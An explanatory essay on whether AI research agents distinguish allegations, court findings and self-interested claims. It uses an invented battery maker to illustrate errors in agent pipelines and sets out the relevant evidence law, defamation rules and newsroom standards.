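# Whether AI research agents distinguish allegations, adjudicated findings and self-interested claims

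## Allegations, findings and self-interested claims, and how a research agent handles them

A research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads sources, takes notes and writes a report with citations. OpenAI released one under the name deep research in February 2025, and Google, Perplexity and Elicit offer similar products. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI says it built its agent for people who work in finance, science, policy and engineering, and for shoppers choosing a car or an appliance. Research on a company or a product soon turns up lawsuits, news stories about lawsuits, court rulings and press releases. A good report should include a regulator's accusation that a company hid test results, a court's conclusion that it did, and the company's denial. Readers would not trust these equally, but they can tell which is which only if the report distinguishes them.

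### Who speaks, who has tested it, who gains

An *allegation* is a statement by a party, a witness or an authority that someone did wrong, which no body with the power to decide the matter has ruled on yet. An *adjudicated finding* is a conclusion of fact or liability that a court, jury, tribunal or regulator reaches after a procedure for testing the claim. A *self-interested claim* is a statement by someone who gains if others believe it, such as a company's press release about its own product.

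These definitions depend on who is making the statement, who has tested it, and who benefits if it is believed. Those are separate questions, so one statement can fit two definitions. A homeowner who sues a manufacturer for damages is making an allegation, and it is self-interested because she gets money if she wins. A neighbour who testifies that he saw the fire start may gain nothing either way. When a news story cites a regulator, the statement could be an allegation or a finding. It is an allegation if the regulator is suing in court, and a finding if the regulator has held a hearing and ruled, where the law gives it that power.

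A statement in any of these categories can be true or false. Plaintiffs are often right, juries sometimes err, and a company's flattering description of its product may be accurate. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark for research agents that Perplexity built from its own users' requests, ranked Perplexity's agent first. Perplexity gains from that result, which is a good reason to want an independent measurement but doesn't prove the ranking wrong. Perplexity published the tasks, so others can run them. Researchers use the term *motivational vigilance* for adjusting how much one believes a speaker according to the speaker's intentions and incentives. This adjustment can also increase belief. In its launch post, OpenAI promised fully documented output with clear citations, but also conceded that the agent "may struggle with distinguishing authoritative information from rumors" and often failed to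 convey uncertainty. The concession deserves more credit than the promise because it didn't help sell the product, at least as a description of the first version.

Even a court's judgment is only partly findings, because judges commonly set out what each side argued before they give their own conclusions. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), a paper on extracting court-established facts from criminal judgments by machine, uses a prompt that restricts a language model to the passage describing the act for which the court convicts the accused. That passage gives the act's time, place, manner and consequence, and the intent or negligence behind it. It must be exact enough that nobody could mistake the act for another, because it also protects the accused from a second trial for the same act.

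The *legal status* of an accusation is the stage it has reached: investigated, alleged, charged, settled, found, appealed, overturned or dismissed. *Attribution* means telling the reader in the text who makes a claim ("the regulator alleges that..."). A *citation* is a link or reference to the page a statement is based on, and a sentence can have a citation but no attribution. A *hedge* is a word or phrase, such as "reportedly", that marks a claim as uncertain. *Provenance* is the record of where a claim came from and what has happened to it since.

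### The battery maker

Quillmar, an invented company, sells a battery pack that stores solar power at home. In March 2022 a safety regulator sues Quillmar, alleging that it knew its packs could catch fire and hid the test results from buyers. In a press release the same day, Quillmar denies the claim and calls its pack the safest home battery on sale. In June 2023 the two sides settle. Quillmar pays $40 million and admits nothing, and no judge or jury ever rules on whether it hid the test results. In May 2024, in a separate suit brought by a homeowner, a jury finds that a defect in a Quillmar pack caused the fire in her house and awards her $6 million. In February 2025 an appeals court overturns the verdict because the trial judge wrongly admitted expert testimony, and it orders a new trial.

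| Document | A sentence that reports it correctly | A sentence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's complaint, March 2022 | The regulator alleges that Quillmar hid tests showing a fire risk. | Quillmar hid tests showing a fire risk. |
| Quillmar's press release, March 2022 | Quillmar denies the allegation and calls its pack the safest home battery on sale. | Quillmar, which makes the safest home battery on sale, denies the allegation. |
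| The settlement, June 2023 | Quillmar paid $40 million to settle the regulator's suit, without admitting wrongdoing. | Quillmar paid a $40 million fine for hiding tests. |
| The jury's verdict, May 2024 | A jury found that a defect in a Quillmar pack caused a house fire; an appeals court later overturned the verdict. | A jury found that Quillmar knew its packs were dangerous. |
| The appeals court's ruling, February 2025 | An appeals court overturned the verdict over expert testimony and ordered a new trial. | An appeals court cleared Quillmar's batteries. |

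Some of the sentences on the right may be true, and Quillmar may well have hidden the tests, but the documents beside those sentences don't support them. The jury ruled on a defect in one pack and was never asked what Quillmar knew, which was the subject of the regulator's case. The appeals court ruled on a mistake at the trial, which made the homeowner's claim an allegation again, so calling Quillmar "cleared" overstates in its favour as much as "fine" does against it. Before February 2025, the first half of the correct sentence about the verdict would have been enough.

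### From search to citation

Published accounts divide a research agent's work in slightly different ways. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) lists four stages: planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes commercial and academic systems as increasingly converging on a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) gives the most detailed description of a single design. Its agent, Munin, works on scientific papers, but it is easy to imagine using its parts on Quillmar.

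Munin first breaks the question into sub-questions, each marked open, resolved or unresolvable, and it can add more as it reads. Every section of its finished report must be based on a sub-question, so the plan can miss a distinction, such as that between an allegation and a finding, before the first search. For example, "What did Quillmar hide?" assumes the regulator is right that Quillmar hid something, which is still undecided. If no sub-question covers what later happened to the verdict, the plan doesn't require the agent to check.

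The agent then runs a search, which returns a title, an address and a short extract for each result, and decides which pages to open. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of errors built from the step-by-step logs of such systems. It uses the term "surface-level skimming" for relying on the extracts without opening the pages. If an extract drops the last two words of a headline like "Quillmar hid fire tests, regulator alleges", the allegation becomes a statement of fact.

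Search results also determine whose account the agent reads. FutureSearch evaluated OpenAI's agent soon after its launch and reported that the agent frequently chose company blogs or spam sites over authoritative sources. In an engineering account quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic reports that its early research agents consistently chose content farms over academic PDFs and personal blogs that ranked lower, and that instructions about source quality helped to resolve the problem. Both observations date from the first half of 2025 and describe systems that have since been replaced. But whichever model the agent uses, a press release written to rank well has an advantage over a court docket in search results.

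The harder problem arises when the agent never finds the relevant page. *Knowing the Store* (2026), a paper on agents' long-term memory, gives the example of a user who plans a Saturday hike and then cancels it. An agent that retrieves the plan but misses the cancellation answers from a plan that no longer applies. The same can happen with a verdict that is later reversed. The page about the verdict doesn't mention the reversal nine months later, and an agent that already has a clear answer has little reason to keep looking. A commentary from the University of Sydney (2025) listed missed "major legal rulings" among the faults that early tests had exposed in OpenAI's agent. Even when a ruling turns up in the search, the agent may discard it before reading it in full. Munin gathers roughly 100 candidates and picks 25 to 30 for full reading. Fischer and colleagues point out that the user cannot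 distinguish a wrongly discarded paper from one that was never there, so they tune the screening to keep too much. An appellate opinion on expert testimony that doesn't mention fires in its opening lines is the sort of document that a less cautious screener would drop.

Research agents can also misread their sources. Munin's reading component must quote the exact sentence that supports an answer or report that it found none. This prevents much fabrication, but in about 9% of its positive answers the component quoted a real sentence and misinterpreted it. In a legal document, the obvious risk is mistaking the judge's summary of the plaintiff's case for the judge's own view. Models can also mix up the parties. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), a legal expert who reviewed machine-written summaries of Icelandic court rulings found that the model occasionally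 confused which party had appealed or made a particular claim.

The agent turns what it reads into notes. Each note in Munin has fields for the claim, a value, a unit, a supporting quote, the reference and the sub-question it serves. These fields are enough for a binding constant or a melting point, and they let the system catch two papers that disagree. But no field records who made the claim or what stage a proceeding has reached. If a note's claim were "hid fire-test results", the note would show that this was a regulator's allegation only if the quote happened to include "the regulator alleges that".

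Research agents compress what they read because a language model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once. In Anthropic's design, as Willison quotes it, a lead agent hands parts of the question to subagents, which search in parallel and condense what they find before passing it up. A subagent that has read the whole complaint against Quillmar might send back "hid fire-test results (2022)". The lead agent has not read the complaint, so it cannot restore the attribution to the regulator unless it opens the page again. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, observes that designers build compression to drop qualifiers, and a claim's standing tends to be lost with them. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two memory products that rewrite conversations into stored facts, using constructed sessions in which someone mentions early on that a colleague has become an administrator.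 Both products updated the record when a later remark in the same session took the role away, but when the change happened in a session they never saw, both kept the promotion as a fact with nothing to mark it as old. These were assistants' memories, not research notes, so the result is only suggestive for research agents, though the task of shortening text while keeping the facts is much the same.

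In Munin's design, a statement passes through what Fischer and colleagues call "three lossy hops" on its way into the report: from quote to note, from note to section, and from section to finished document. To limit the loss, they have the system draft from the original quotes. Drafting also brings together statements that were separate in the sources. A section on Quillmar's safety record might mention both the hidden tests and the jury, and an agent could combine them into "a jury found that Quillmar had hidden tests", a claim no source makes even though each half has a source. When sources directly conflict, Yu and colleagues describe agents that rely on whichever source they met first or found most prominent. If that source was the press release, the report adopts the denial as its main account.

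At the last step, citation, Munin records whether the agent read the full text, the abstract or only an extract of each source. It also checks that cited papers and web addresses appeared in the search results. Neither measure would stop the agent from stating an allegation as fact, for example by writing "Quillmar hid tests showing a fire risk" and linking to the regulator's complaint. The link works and the page contains the claim. The link might even earn credit under *DRACO*, which scores reports on accuracy, analysis, presentation and citation, and whose citation criteria reward links to primary documents such as complaints. *DRACO* has no separate category for whether a claim is an allegation, a finding or self-interested, although the experts who write the criteria for a given task could include a test of this.

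### Six errors, and why most are not hallucinations

Evidence on how AI systems handle allegations, findings and self-interested claims comes from experiments, audits and court cases that use different vocabularies, but six terms are enough to classify it.

| Error | What goes wrong | Quillmar example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution lost | The report repeats a claim without the person or body that made it. | "Quillmar hid tests showing a fire risk." |
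| Status raised | The report gives a claim a higher standing than its source does. | "The regulator's suit established that Quillmar hid tests." |
| Status out of date | The report gives a stage that later events have replaced. | "Quillmar owes a homeowner $6 million after a jury verdict", written in 2026. |
| Accusation invented | No source makes the accusation. | "Prosecutors have charged Quillmar's chief executive with fraud." |
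| Accusation pinned on the wrong party | The accusation is real, but the report names the wrong accused or the wrong accuser. | "The regulator sued Quillmar's cell supplier for hiding tests." |
| Self-description stated as fact | The report adopts a party's account of itself in its own voice. | "Quillmar makes the safest home battery on sale." |

The first two often occur together, because a sentence without attribution reads as established fact, but they can also occur separately. The sentence saying that the suit "established" something names the regulator but presents its allegation as a finding.

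In work on language models, "hallucination" means content that the sources do not support, and the invented fraud charge is a clear example. Putting the supplier in Quillmar's place is a similar error, because the accusation exists but not against that company. In the other four errors, the claim can match its source in everything but its standing. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, gives the example of an agent that hears "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and stores a dated statement that Alice now has administrator status. Kwon calls this factwashing and notes that a metric for factual accuracy would pass it, because the fact is kept and only the sign that it was hearsay is lost. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) classifies the ways a summary can be hard to judge against its source. It has a related category, decontextualization, for sentences that change the meaning of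 the source by removing crucial context.

A second language model can miss many misleading memories when used as a check. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon gave two models sources paired with stored memories and asked whether each memory would mislead a later reader. Of the twenty memories that a human labeller had marked as misleading, the smaller model missed fourteen and the larger one missed ten. The models explained that the memories they let through kept the "core fact", which was true but didn't settle whether they would mislead. Kwon tried only one wording of the question, and another might do better.

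Some dropped attributions do no harm, however. Kwon remarks that a news summary that leaves out "according to the AP" is working as intended, and found that in business email the missing qualifiers were mostly harmless because nobody disputed the claims they had been attached to. A report can take the address of Quillmar's head office from Quillmar's website without naming the source, but it must attribute Quillmar's claim to make "the safest home battery on sale" and the regulator's charge that Quillmar hid the tests.

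## How the law separates an allegation from a finding

An undisputed fact, such as an address, can be stated without attribution. In litigation almost everything is disputed, so courts have had to settle what each document in a case establishes and who may rely on it. A lawsuit or prosecution produces a series of decisions, most of which answer a narrower question than whether the defendant did what is alleged. The table follows cases through the US courts. The stages in England and Wales are broadly similar, with the same main standards of proof at trial, but there are no longer grand juries.

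| Stage in a US case | What the decision-maker has concluded | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | An authority wants to know more. | Low, and it varies with the authority |
| Civil complaint | Nothing yet; a plaintiff has made an accusation. | None, beyond the lawyer's duty to make a reasonable inquiry before filing |
| Judge refuses to dismiss the complaint | The plaintiff would have a legal claim if the stated facts were true. | Plausibility |
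| Judge refuses summary judgment | The parties genuinely dispute a fact that matters, so the case needs a trial. | Whether a reasonable jury could find for either side |
| Civil verdict | The defendant is, or is not, liable on the claims the jury considered. | Usually, more likely than not |
| Indictment | A grand jury sees enough evidence to put the accused on trial. | Probable cause |
| Conviction after trial | The accused committed the crime. | Proof beyond a reasonable doubt |
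| Acquittal | The prosecution did not prove the charge. | The same |
| Appeal | The trial court did, or did not, make an error serious enough to change the result. | Depends on the type of error; appeals judges rarely hear witnesses |

An indictment is an allegation, however detailed. The grand jury usually hears only the prosecutor's side, and it needs only probable cause to indict, which is a far lower standard than the proof beyond a reasonable doubt needed to convict. Civil trials also use a lower standard than criminal trials, usually a preponderance of the evidence, so a criminal jury can acquit a man and a civil jury can hold him liable for the same act without either being wrong.

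A defendant who pleads guilty admits the offence in court, but one who pleads *nolo contendere*, or no contest, accepts a conviction without admitting the facts. After a no-contest plea, it is therefore correct to write "she was convicted" but not "she admitted it".

### Rulings that assume the accusation is true

A US ruling on a motion to dismiss can look like a finding to anyone who starts reading in the middle. The defendant files this motion early and argues that the plaintiff would have no case even if every alleged fact were true. The judge therefore has to assume that those facts are true, and rules without hearing witnesses or weighing evidence.

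The leading federal case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone and internet subscribers alleged that the regional phone companies had conspired to keep out new competitors and stay off each other's territory. The Court took the allegations as true "even if doubtful in fact", and noted that a well-drafted complaint may go ahead even when a judge thinks the plaintiff will probably never prove it. But it held that the trial court should dismiss this complaint, because the subscribers had mostly described companies behaving alike, which companies may do by agreement or because each responds independently to the same market.

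The Supreme Court never decided whether the phone companies had conspired, and a ruling for the subscribers wouldn't have decided it either. It would be as wrong to write that the Court cleared the companies of conspiracy as to write that it found that they had conspired. The trial court dismissed the case, an appeals court revived it, and the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court. A writer who had found only the appeals court's decision would describe the lawsuit as still live.

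Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the assumption in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). Javaid Iqbal, whom US authorities detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001, alleged that senior officials had approved harsh conditions for him because of his race, religion or national origin. The Court held that his complaint did not state enough facts to proceed against them. It explained, in a passage reprinted in the *Iqbal Part IV.A casebook supplement*, that judges must accept a complaint's factual statements but not its legal conclusions. For example, a judge would assume that Quillmar's managers deleted a file of test results if a complaint alleged it, but would not accept a bare statement that Quillmar "committed fraud". The facts that the judge accepts must then make liability plausible, which means more than merely possible but not necessarily probable.

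Judges often state only once, near the start of an opinion, that they are assuming the complaint's allegations are true, and then narrate those allegations in the ordinary past tense. Ten pages later, "Quillmar's managers deleted the file" reads like a finding. A research agent that retrieves only that passage sees a judge's words but not the warning that they only restate an allegation. The agent can accurately report that the judge allowed the suit to proceed, but not that the judge found evidence that Quillmar hid tests, because the judge had no evidence to consider.

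The test gets harder as a case goes on. The Court said in *Twombly* that a plaintiff alleging an antitrust conspiracy must offer evidence at summary judgment that tends to rule out the possibility that the companies acted independently, and that proof at trial must also include such evidence.

### Settlements, and what the SEC used to forbid

A settlement ends a dispute without deciding it, but the document recording it may be titled "judgment" or "order". For example, in a typical federal court settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the securities laws, the defendant signs a consent setting out the terms, and the SEC asks the judge to enter a consent judgment that incorporates them. The defendant then has a court judgment against it, and often must pay, although no court has tested the accusation. The SEC acknowledges in its *Rescission of Policy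 Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026) that by settling it gives up the chance to obtain findings of fact and conclusions of law.

The SEC can also bring a case as an administrative proceeding, in which the Commission itself is the adjudicator. An SEC order may therefore follow a contested hearing or merely an offer to settle, and a reader can't tell which from the agency's name at the top.

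From 1972 the SEC refused to settle any case involving a sanction unless the defendant promised not to deny the allegations in public. Most defendants didn't admit them either, hence the stock phrase "without admitting or denying". The SEC rescinded this policy effective 21 May 2026 and said it would not enforce earlier defendants' promises. It may still settle without admissions or negotiate for them. It explained, among other things, that most federal agencies, including the Department of Justice, have no such policy, and that it knew of no case it had tried to reopen over a broken promise.

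The date of an SEC settlement therefore affects what a defendant's silence means. "The company has never denied the SEC's allegations" may be true of a case from 2015, but it isn't evidence for the allegations, because the company had signed away the right to deny them. Denials can now appear years after the original coverage. Neily (2026), in *Once Silenced by the SEC, Now Free to Speak*, writes that many people who settled are eager to tell their stories. Neily's publisher, the Cato Institute, had sued over the policy, and the people telling the stories have reputations to repair. Their accounts are self-interested claims that no court has tested, but no court tested the SEC's allegations in those settled cases either. An exception is a defendant who also pleaded guilty or was convicted in a parallel criminal case over the same conduct.

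The litigation over the policy produced several rulings that are easy to overstate. In 2021 a federal appeals court in Washington held that Cato lacked standing, meaning the right to bring the suit, and so did not decide the free speech question. Two other appeals courts upheld the policy, though one left room for challenges to particular settlements. Two judges of a fourth court doubted that the policy was constitutional, but only in a concurring opinion, which is not binding. After the SEC had dropped the policy, the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to it, as reported in Law360's *Justices Turn Away Case Challenging SEC's 'Gag Rule'*. Declining to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits, so it would be wrong to write that the Supreme Court upheld the policy.

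Under Rule 408 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party may not use a settlement to prove or disprove the disputed claim, although it may use one for another purpose, such as showing that a witness is biased. Rule 407 treats repairs similarly. If Quillmar redesigned its battery after a fire, the homeowner could not offer the redesign as proof that the old battery was defective. People settle and redesign products for many reasons, and treating either as a confession would discourage both. A report can mention settlements and redesigns, but it should not present them as admissions.

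### When an earlier judgment counts as proof

Courts don't always accept each other's findings as evidence. In the English case *Hollington v Hewthorn* (1943), people injured in a road collision sued a driver for negligence and tried to use his conviction for careless driving in the same collision as evidence. HSF Kramer's *High court decisions on admissibility of opinion evidence* (2013) recounts that the Court of Appeal refused to admit the conviction and called the criminal court's opinion "irrelevant". Parliament reversed that result in section 11 of the Civil Evidence Act 1968, so a conviction is now admissible in civil proceedings in England and Wales.

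The rest of the rule survived and still applies to findings from earlier civil cases. The House of Lords relied on it when agreeing that an official inquiry's report on the collapse of the bank BCCI would be inadmissible at a trial over the same collapse. *A reminder of the limits of earlier factual findings in subsequent proceedings* (Curtis, 2026) describes a recent High Court case in which the judge held the findings of an employment tribunal, and of the appeal tribunal above it, irrelevant and inadmissible. Curtis explains that the judge hearing a case should decide all of its issues, however distinguished or thorough the earlier decision-maker was. Parliament sometimes makes exceptions. *175 Evidence* (Better Regulation, 2024) reproduces a UK provision that makes a civil court's finding of "infringing conduct" admissible as evidence that the conduct occurred, in proceedings under the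 same chapter of the statute.

The federal rule in the United States also favours convictions. Rule 803(22) admits a final judgment of conviction to prove any fact essential to it, if the crime was punishable by more than a year in prison and the conviction did not rest on a no-contest plea. The treatise section *§ 33.17 Judgment of Previous Conviction* explains that criminal judgments are reliable because they follow either a guilty plea with procedural safeguards or proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The other side may still rebut the conviction. In the treatise's example, a man sued on a fire insurance policy, and the jury found for him even though it heard that he had been convicted of arson.

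Acquittals get no such exception. According to the law blog post *Intro to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2012), this is because an acquittal may establish only that the state failed to prove guilt. A jury must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt, even if it thinks the defendant probably committed the crime. The accurate word is therefore "acquitted", not "proved innocent", because the jury was never asked to decide whether the defendant was innocent. The defendant is still entitled to the legal consequences of the verdict, and a report that mentions the charge but omits the acquittal is worse than one that overstates what the acquittal proved.

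Under Rule 803(22), a conviction remains admissible while an appeal is pending, but the other side may reveal the appeal. A writer can likewise report both facts: "A jury convicted him in March, and he has appealed." Readers then learn of the finding without having to wait for the last appeal to end, and they know it could still be overturned.

An earlier civil finding is still useful to a researcher. Separate rules often stop the same parties from reopening an issue that a court has already decided between them, and the exclusion in *Hollington* protects a judge's duty to hear the evidence afresh, which a research agent does not have. The agent may report what an employment tribunal found, but it should name the tribunal, since a different court might decide the same dispute differently.

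### How evidence law handles people with something to gain

Most of what a research agent reads would count as hearsay in court. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, largely because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. If a newspaper quotes a regulator who is quoting an engineer, each statement needs its own exception under Rule 805.

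Whether Quillmar's self-interested press release is hearsay depends on which side offers it. The release is hearsay if Quillmar offers it to prove that its battery is safe, but not if the homeowner offers it against Quillmar, because Rule 801(d)(2) excludes an opposing party's own statements from the definition of hearsay. If the release also said that Quillmar tests every pack for fire risk, the homeowner could use that line to show that the company had test results, even if the line did not hurt Quillmar when it was written. An employee's email also counts as the company's statement if it concerned the employee's work and the employee still had the job when writing it.

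People often confuse this with a *statement against interest*. Rule 804(b)(3) covers speakers who cannot testify, whether or not they are parties, and admits a statement that would have exposed the speaker to liability or financial loss. The theory is that a reasonable person would say such a thing only if they believed it. If a former Quillmar engineer admitted before his death that he had altered the test records, his statement might qualify. In a criminal case, a statement exposing the speaker to criminal liability also needs corroboration, because a defendant could benefit from a false confession by someone the court cannot reach.

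In civil cases, Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8) also admits factual findings from an official investigation authorized by law, unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. The rule covers a safety agency's investigation report but not the accusations in its lawsuit. An American jury could therefore see the kind of inquiry report that the House of Lords would have excluded in England.

An order of the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) amended Rule 801, effective 1 December 2026. When a witness's testimony contradicts their earlier statement, a party can now use that statement to prove what it asserts, even if the witness did not make it under oath. Before the change, a party could do this only if the witness had made the statement under penalty of perjury, at a proceeding or in a deposition.

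In civil cases in England and Wales, the UK Parliament's *Civil Evidence Act 1995* prevents judges from excluding evidence merely because it is hearsay, but requires them to consider how much weight it deserves. The factors they may consider include whether the speaker made the statement at the time of the events, whether it has passed through several people, whether it is an edited account or one made for a particular purpose, and whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent matters. Considering this last factor is a form of motivational vigilance. The Act's approach suits a research agent better than the American rule does, because an agent that excluded all hearsay would exclude almost everything it reads.

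### Repeating someone else's accusation

Defamation law applies to anyone who publishes an accusation. In England and Wales, attributing the accusation to someone else is not a defence by itself. Under the *repetition rule*, a person who repeats a damaging claim and defends it as true must prove the claim itself, not just that somebody made it. Lord Devlin gave the classic statement of the rule in 1963, when he said that nobody escapes liability for a libel by prefacing it with words such as "I have been told that". US courts start from a similar principle.

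The Court of Appeal restated the rule in *Chase v Newsgroup Newspapers Ltd* (2002), a libel case brought by a children's nurse, Elaine Chase. In June 2000 the Sun reported that police were investigating a nurse over the deaths of 18 terminally ill children, and compared the case with those of two notorious killers from the medical professions. In February 2001 the police announced that they had concluded she played no part in hastening any child's death. As part of its defence, the newspaper argued that its stories meant only that there were reasonable grounds to suspect her, and that this was true. It relied heavily on the complaints against her and the investigations that followed.

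The trial judge struck out that part of the defence, and the Court of Appeal agreed. It held that grounds for suspicion must normally come from something the claimant did, though strong circumstantial evidence might occasionally be enough. Other people's accusations, and the inquiries they prompted, were not enough. The newspaper also argued for the low threshold of suspicion that allows police to make an arrest. The court rejected this because an officer may have to act quickly on incomplete information, whereas a publisher usually doesn't have to make a statement at all. The ruling rejected one defence and did not decide the rest of the libel case.

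The judgment is best known for distinguishing three meanings a report of suspected wrongdoing can have, which lawyers now call the *Chase levels*. Law Gazette's *The three degrees, suspicious minds and hearsay* explains what a publisher who pleads truth must prove at each level.

| Level | Sentence about Quillmar | What the publisher must prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1: guilt | Quillmar hid tests showing a fire risk. | That Quillmar did so |
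| 2: reasonable grounds to suspect | There is good reason to suspect that Quillmar hid tests showing a fire risk. | Facts, normally about Quillmar's own conduct, that justify the suspicion |
| 3: grounds to investigate | There are grounds to investigate whether Quillmar hid tests showing a fire risk. | Grounds for an inquiry; the existence of an official one may be enough |

The levels are a shorthand. The High Court (2022) described them as points on a continuum, and in *Brown v Bower and Another* (2017) it warned that they are "not a straitjacket". The level depends on what a reasonable reader would take from the whole publication. The Sun had used "probed" and "suspected", which sound like level 3, but the judge held that its articles could not have so mild a meaning, and the Court of Appeal thought he was clearly right. A report that described Quillmar as "under investigation" in a paragraph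 about convicted fraudsters could also be read as making a more serious allegation, because the surrounding text can cancel the hedge.

At level 2, the grounds for suspicion must have existed when the publisher published the story. Evidence found later cannot justify the story, and a later exoneration does not make it wrong. But for someone who reads the story afterwards, the exoneration may be the most important fact about the case.

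The repetition rule alone would make it legally risky to report any trial. A publisher who had to prove the allegation might not dare to print even an accurate sentence such as "The regulator alleges that Quillmar hid tests." The *fair report privilege* removes much of that risk. In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 1996 gives absolute protection to fair and accurate reports of public court proceedings if they are published at the time of the proceedings. In the United States, the privilege is mainly a matter of state law, and most states protect fair and accurate accounts of official proceedings. State courts have disagreed about whether it covers a complaint on which no judge has yet acted.

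To get this protection, a writer has to make clear that the text is reporting a proceeding and report that proceeding accurately, as a good research report should anyway. "The regulator alleges in its complaint that Quillmar hid tests" can qualify. "Quillmar hid tests", with a link to the complaint, may not, because the reader has no sign that the claim comes from a lawsuit. "A court found that Quillmar hid tests" does not qualify, because it misreports an allegation as a finding. If the accusation appears only in an anonymous web post, this privilege will not protect a writer who repeats it, even with careful attribution.

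## How journalists report accusations and press releases

Defamation law gives reporters much more reason to be careful with an accusation than with a company's praise of its own product, because few people sue over praise. News organizations publish their own rules for reporting both.

### Naming the accuser

The Associated Press (AP) is a US news agency that supplies stories to other outlets. *The Associated Press Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) tells AP reporters to attribute anything that someone could reasonably dispute. They should name the source, explain why that person is credible, and say when they are quoting a written document such as a news release.

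AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, a post about the agency's standards, also requires attribution in the same sentence as the information, just before or after it. A citation alone would not satisfy this rule. If later paragraphs give more details from the same source, the reporter should repeat the attribution unless the context makes it perfectly clear. Judges often state only once that they are assuming a complaint is true. If an editor cuts most of a story that follows AP's rule, the remaining paragraphs will usually still name the accuser. A research agent that reads only an extract is therefore less likely to mistake an allegation for a fact in such a story than in a judicial opinion.

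The rule exempts facts that AP's own staff witnessed, gathered or confirmed. Similarly, the BBC says its journalists should normally attribute claims and allegations they cannot corroborate. If a newspaper obtained Quillmar's test results, along with emails ordering staff to withhold them, it could report in its own voice that Quillmar hid the tests. It would not need to wait for a court ruling, though it might later have to prove the claim in court. Anyone who repeats the story without having seen the emails should credit the newspaper. Research agents are nearly always in that position, because they do not witness events or interview people.

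### Why "alleged" is a weak safeguard

Reporters also have to state the legal status of an accusation correctly. According to a textbook chapter from NC State University, AP prefers "indicted on a charge of killing" because a reporter cannot say that a defendant killed someone until a judge or jury convicts the defendant. For the same reason, AP reporters call a victim "murdered" only after a conviction.

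AP's stylebook, as quoted by Poynter (2003), a journalism training institute, requires writers who use "alleged" to specify who is making the allegation. In a criminal case, the source should be an arrest record, an indictment or a public official connected with the case. "Alleged" on its own doesn't identify the accuser, so "Quillmar's alleged cover-up" could refer to a regulator's lawsuit, a rival's remark or an anonymous post.

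Writers can also apply "alleged" to the wrong thing. Merrill Perlman, a former copy editor at the New York Times, writes in the Columbia Journalism Review that some critics think the "alleged" in "alleged murderer" protects a publisher from a libel suit no better than "cute" would. The New York Times stylebook prefers phrases such as "accused of" and "charged with", and if a writer has to use "alleged", it should describe the offence and not the suspect. AP also warns against using the word for an event that certainly happened. "The alleged fire" would suggest that there may have been no fire, when the dispute is over its cause. "Alleged victim" can sound like doubt about the person who made the complaint, so Poynter's columnist recommended "the accuser".

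Counting hedges would therefore be a poor test of an AI-written report. The phrase "the alleged fire at the home of a Quillmar customer" contains a hedge, but it casts doubt on the fire, the only thing nobody disputes.

### The reply and the outcome

AP requires reporters to make significant efforts to reach anyone a story may portray negatively, and to give them a reasonable amount of time to respond. If the reporter can't reach them, the story must explain what the reporter tried. The BBC's *Guidance* (2025) calls a right of reply to serious allegations a fairness obligation under the code of Ofcom, the UK broadcasting regulator. It adds that a reply can help with fact-checking. The reply can be an interview, a written statement or a note of a phone call. The Society of Professional Journalists, a US association, tells reporters in its code of ethics to seek responses from people facing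 criticism or allegations.

A research agent usually can't phone Quillmar, but it can search for a published reply, such as the March 2022 press release. If it finds nothing, it can write that it found no public response. It should not write that Quillmar "did not respond", because that implies someone asked.

Fairness also seems to require reporting an acquittal as prominently as the charge. The Society of Professional Journalists comes close to this when it tells reporters to keep updating a story throughout its life, but AP's statement of principles has no rule on the prominence of outcomes. AP requires corrections to be labeled as corrections and asks subscribers who used the wrong information to publish them too. But an accurate story about a charge contains no error, so a later acquittal doesn't trigger a correction, and the old story stays online unchanged. AP has stopped naming suspects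 in minor crime stories. It sometimes ran these as briefs because they were odd and published no follow-up, so anyone who found one years later would learn of the arrest but not the outcome.

### Wikipedia's rule for volunteers

Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living people presumes people innocent until a court convicts them. Accusations, investigations, arrests and charges do not amount to a conviction. If the person is not a public figure, Wikipedia's volunteer editors must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion that the person committed a crime, or was accused of one, until there is a conviction. They can include an allegation against a public figure if it is noteworthy and several reliable publications have documented it, and they should include any denial. If two proceedings reach results that seem to conflict, and neither overrules the other, editors should explain both,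 as when a criminal jury acquits a man and a civil jury holds him liable.

The policy also bars editors from using trial transcripts and other court records to support claims about a living person. They have to rely mainly on what reliable publications have written about the case. By contrast, the citation criteria in the *DRACO* benchmark reward links to primary documents. An editor or agent that reads the complaint may mistake an allegation for a finding, while one that reads only the coverage may repeat a journalist's mistake of the same kind.

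The policy would protect Quillmar's chief executive but not normally Quillmar itself, since it doesn't usually apply to companies.

### What a press release can prove

AP staff may not publish a news release in its original form. They may use information and quotations from it once they have judged its credibility and added material from other sources, and they must credit the release. Quillmar's release is excellent evidence that the company denied the regulator's claim in March 2022 and that it calls its pack the safest on sale. To find out whether the pack is safe, a reporter would need fire-service records or tests by a laboratory that Quillmar doesn't pay.

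Reuters' *Standards & Values* requires motivational vigilance, telling its journalists to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive. It also tells them to try to disprove their own stories. The Online News Association's *Sources* warns reporters against asking a drug's maker to recommend an expert, because the company is unlikely to suggest one who thinks the drug is dangerous. The company's choice can therefore bias what the reporter hears even if the expert has no stake in the drug.

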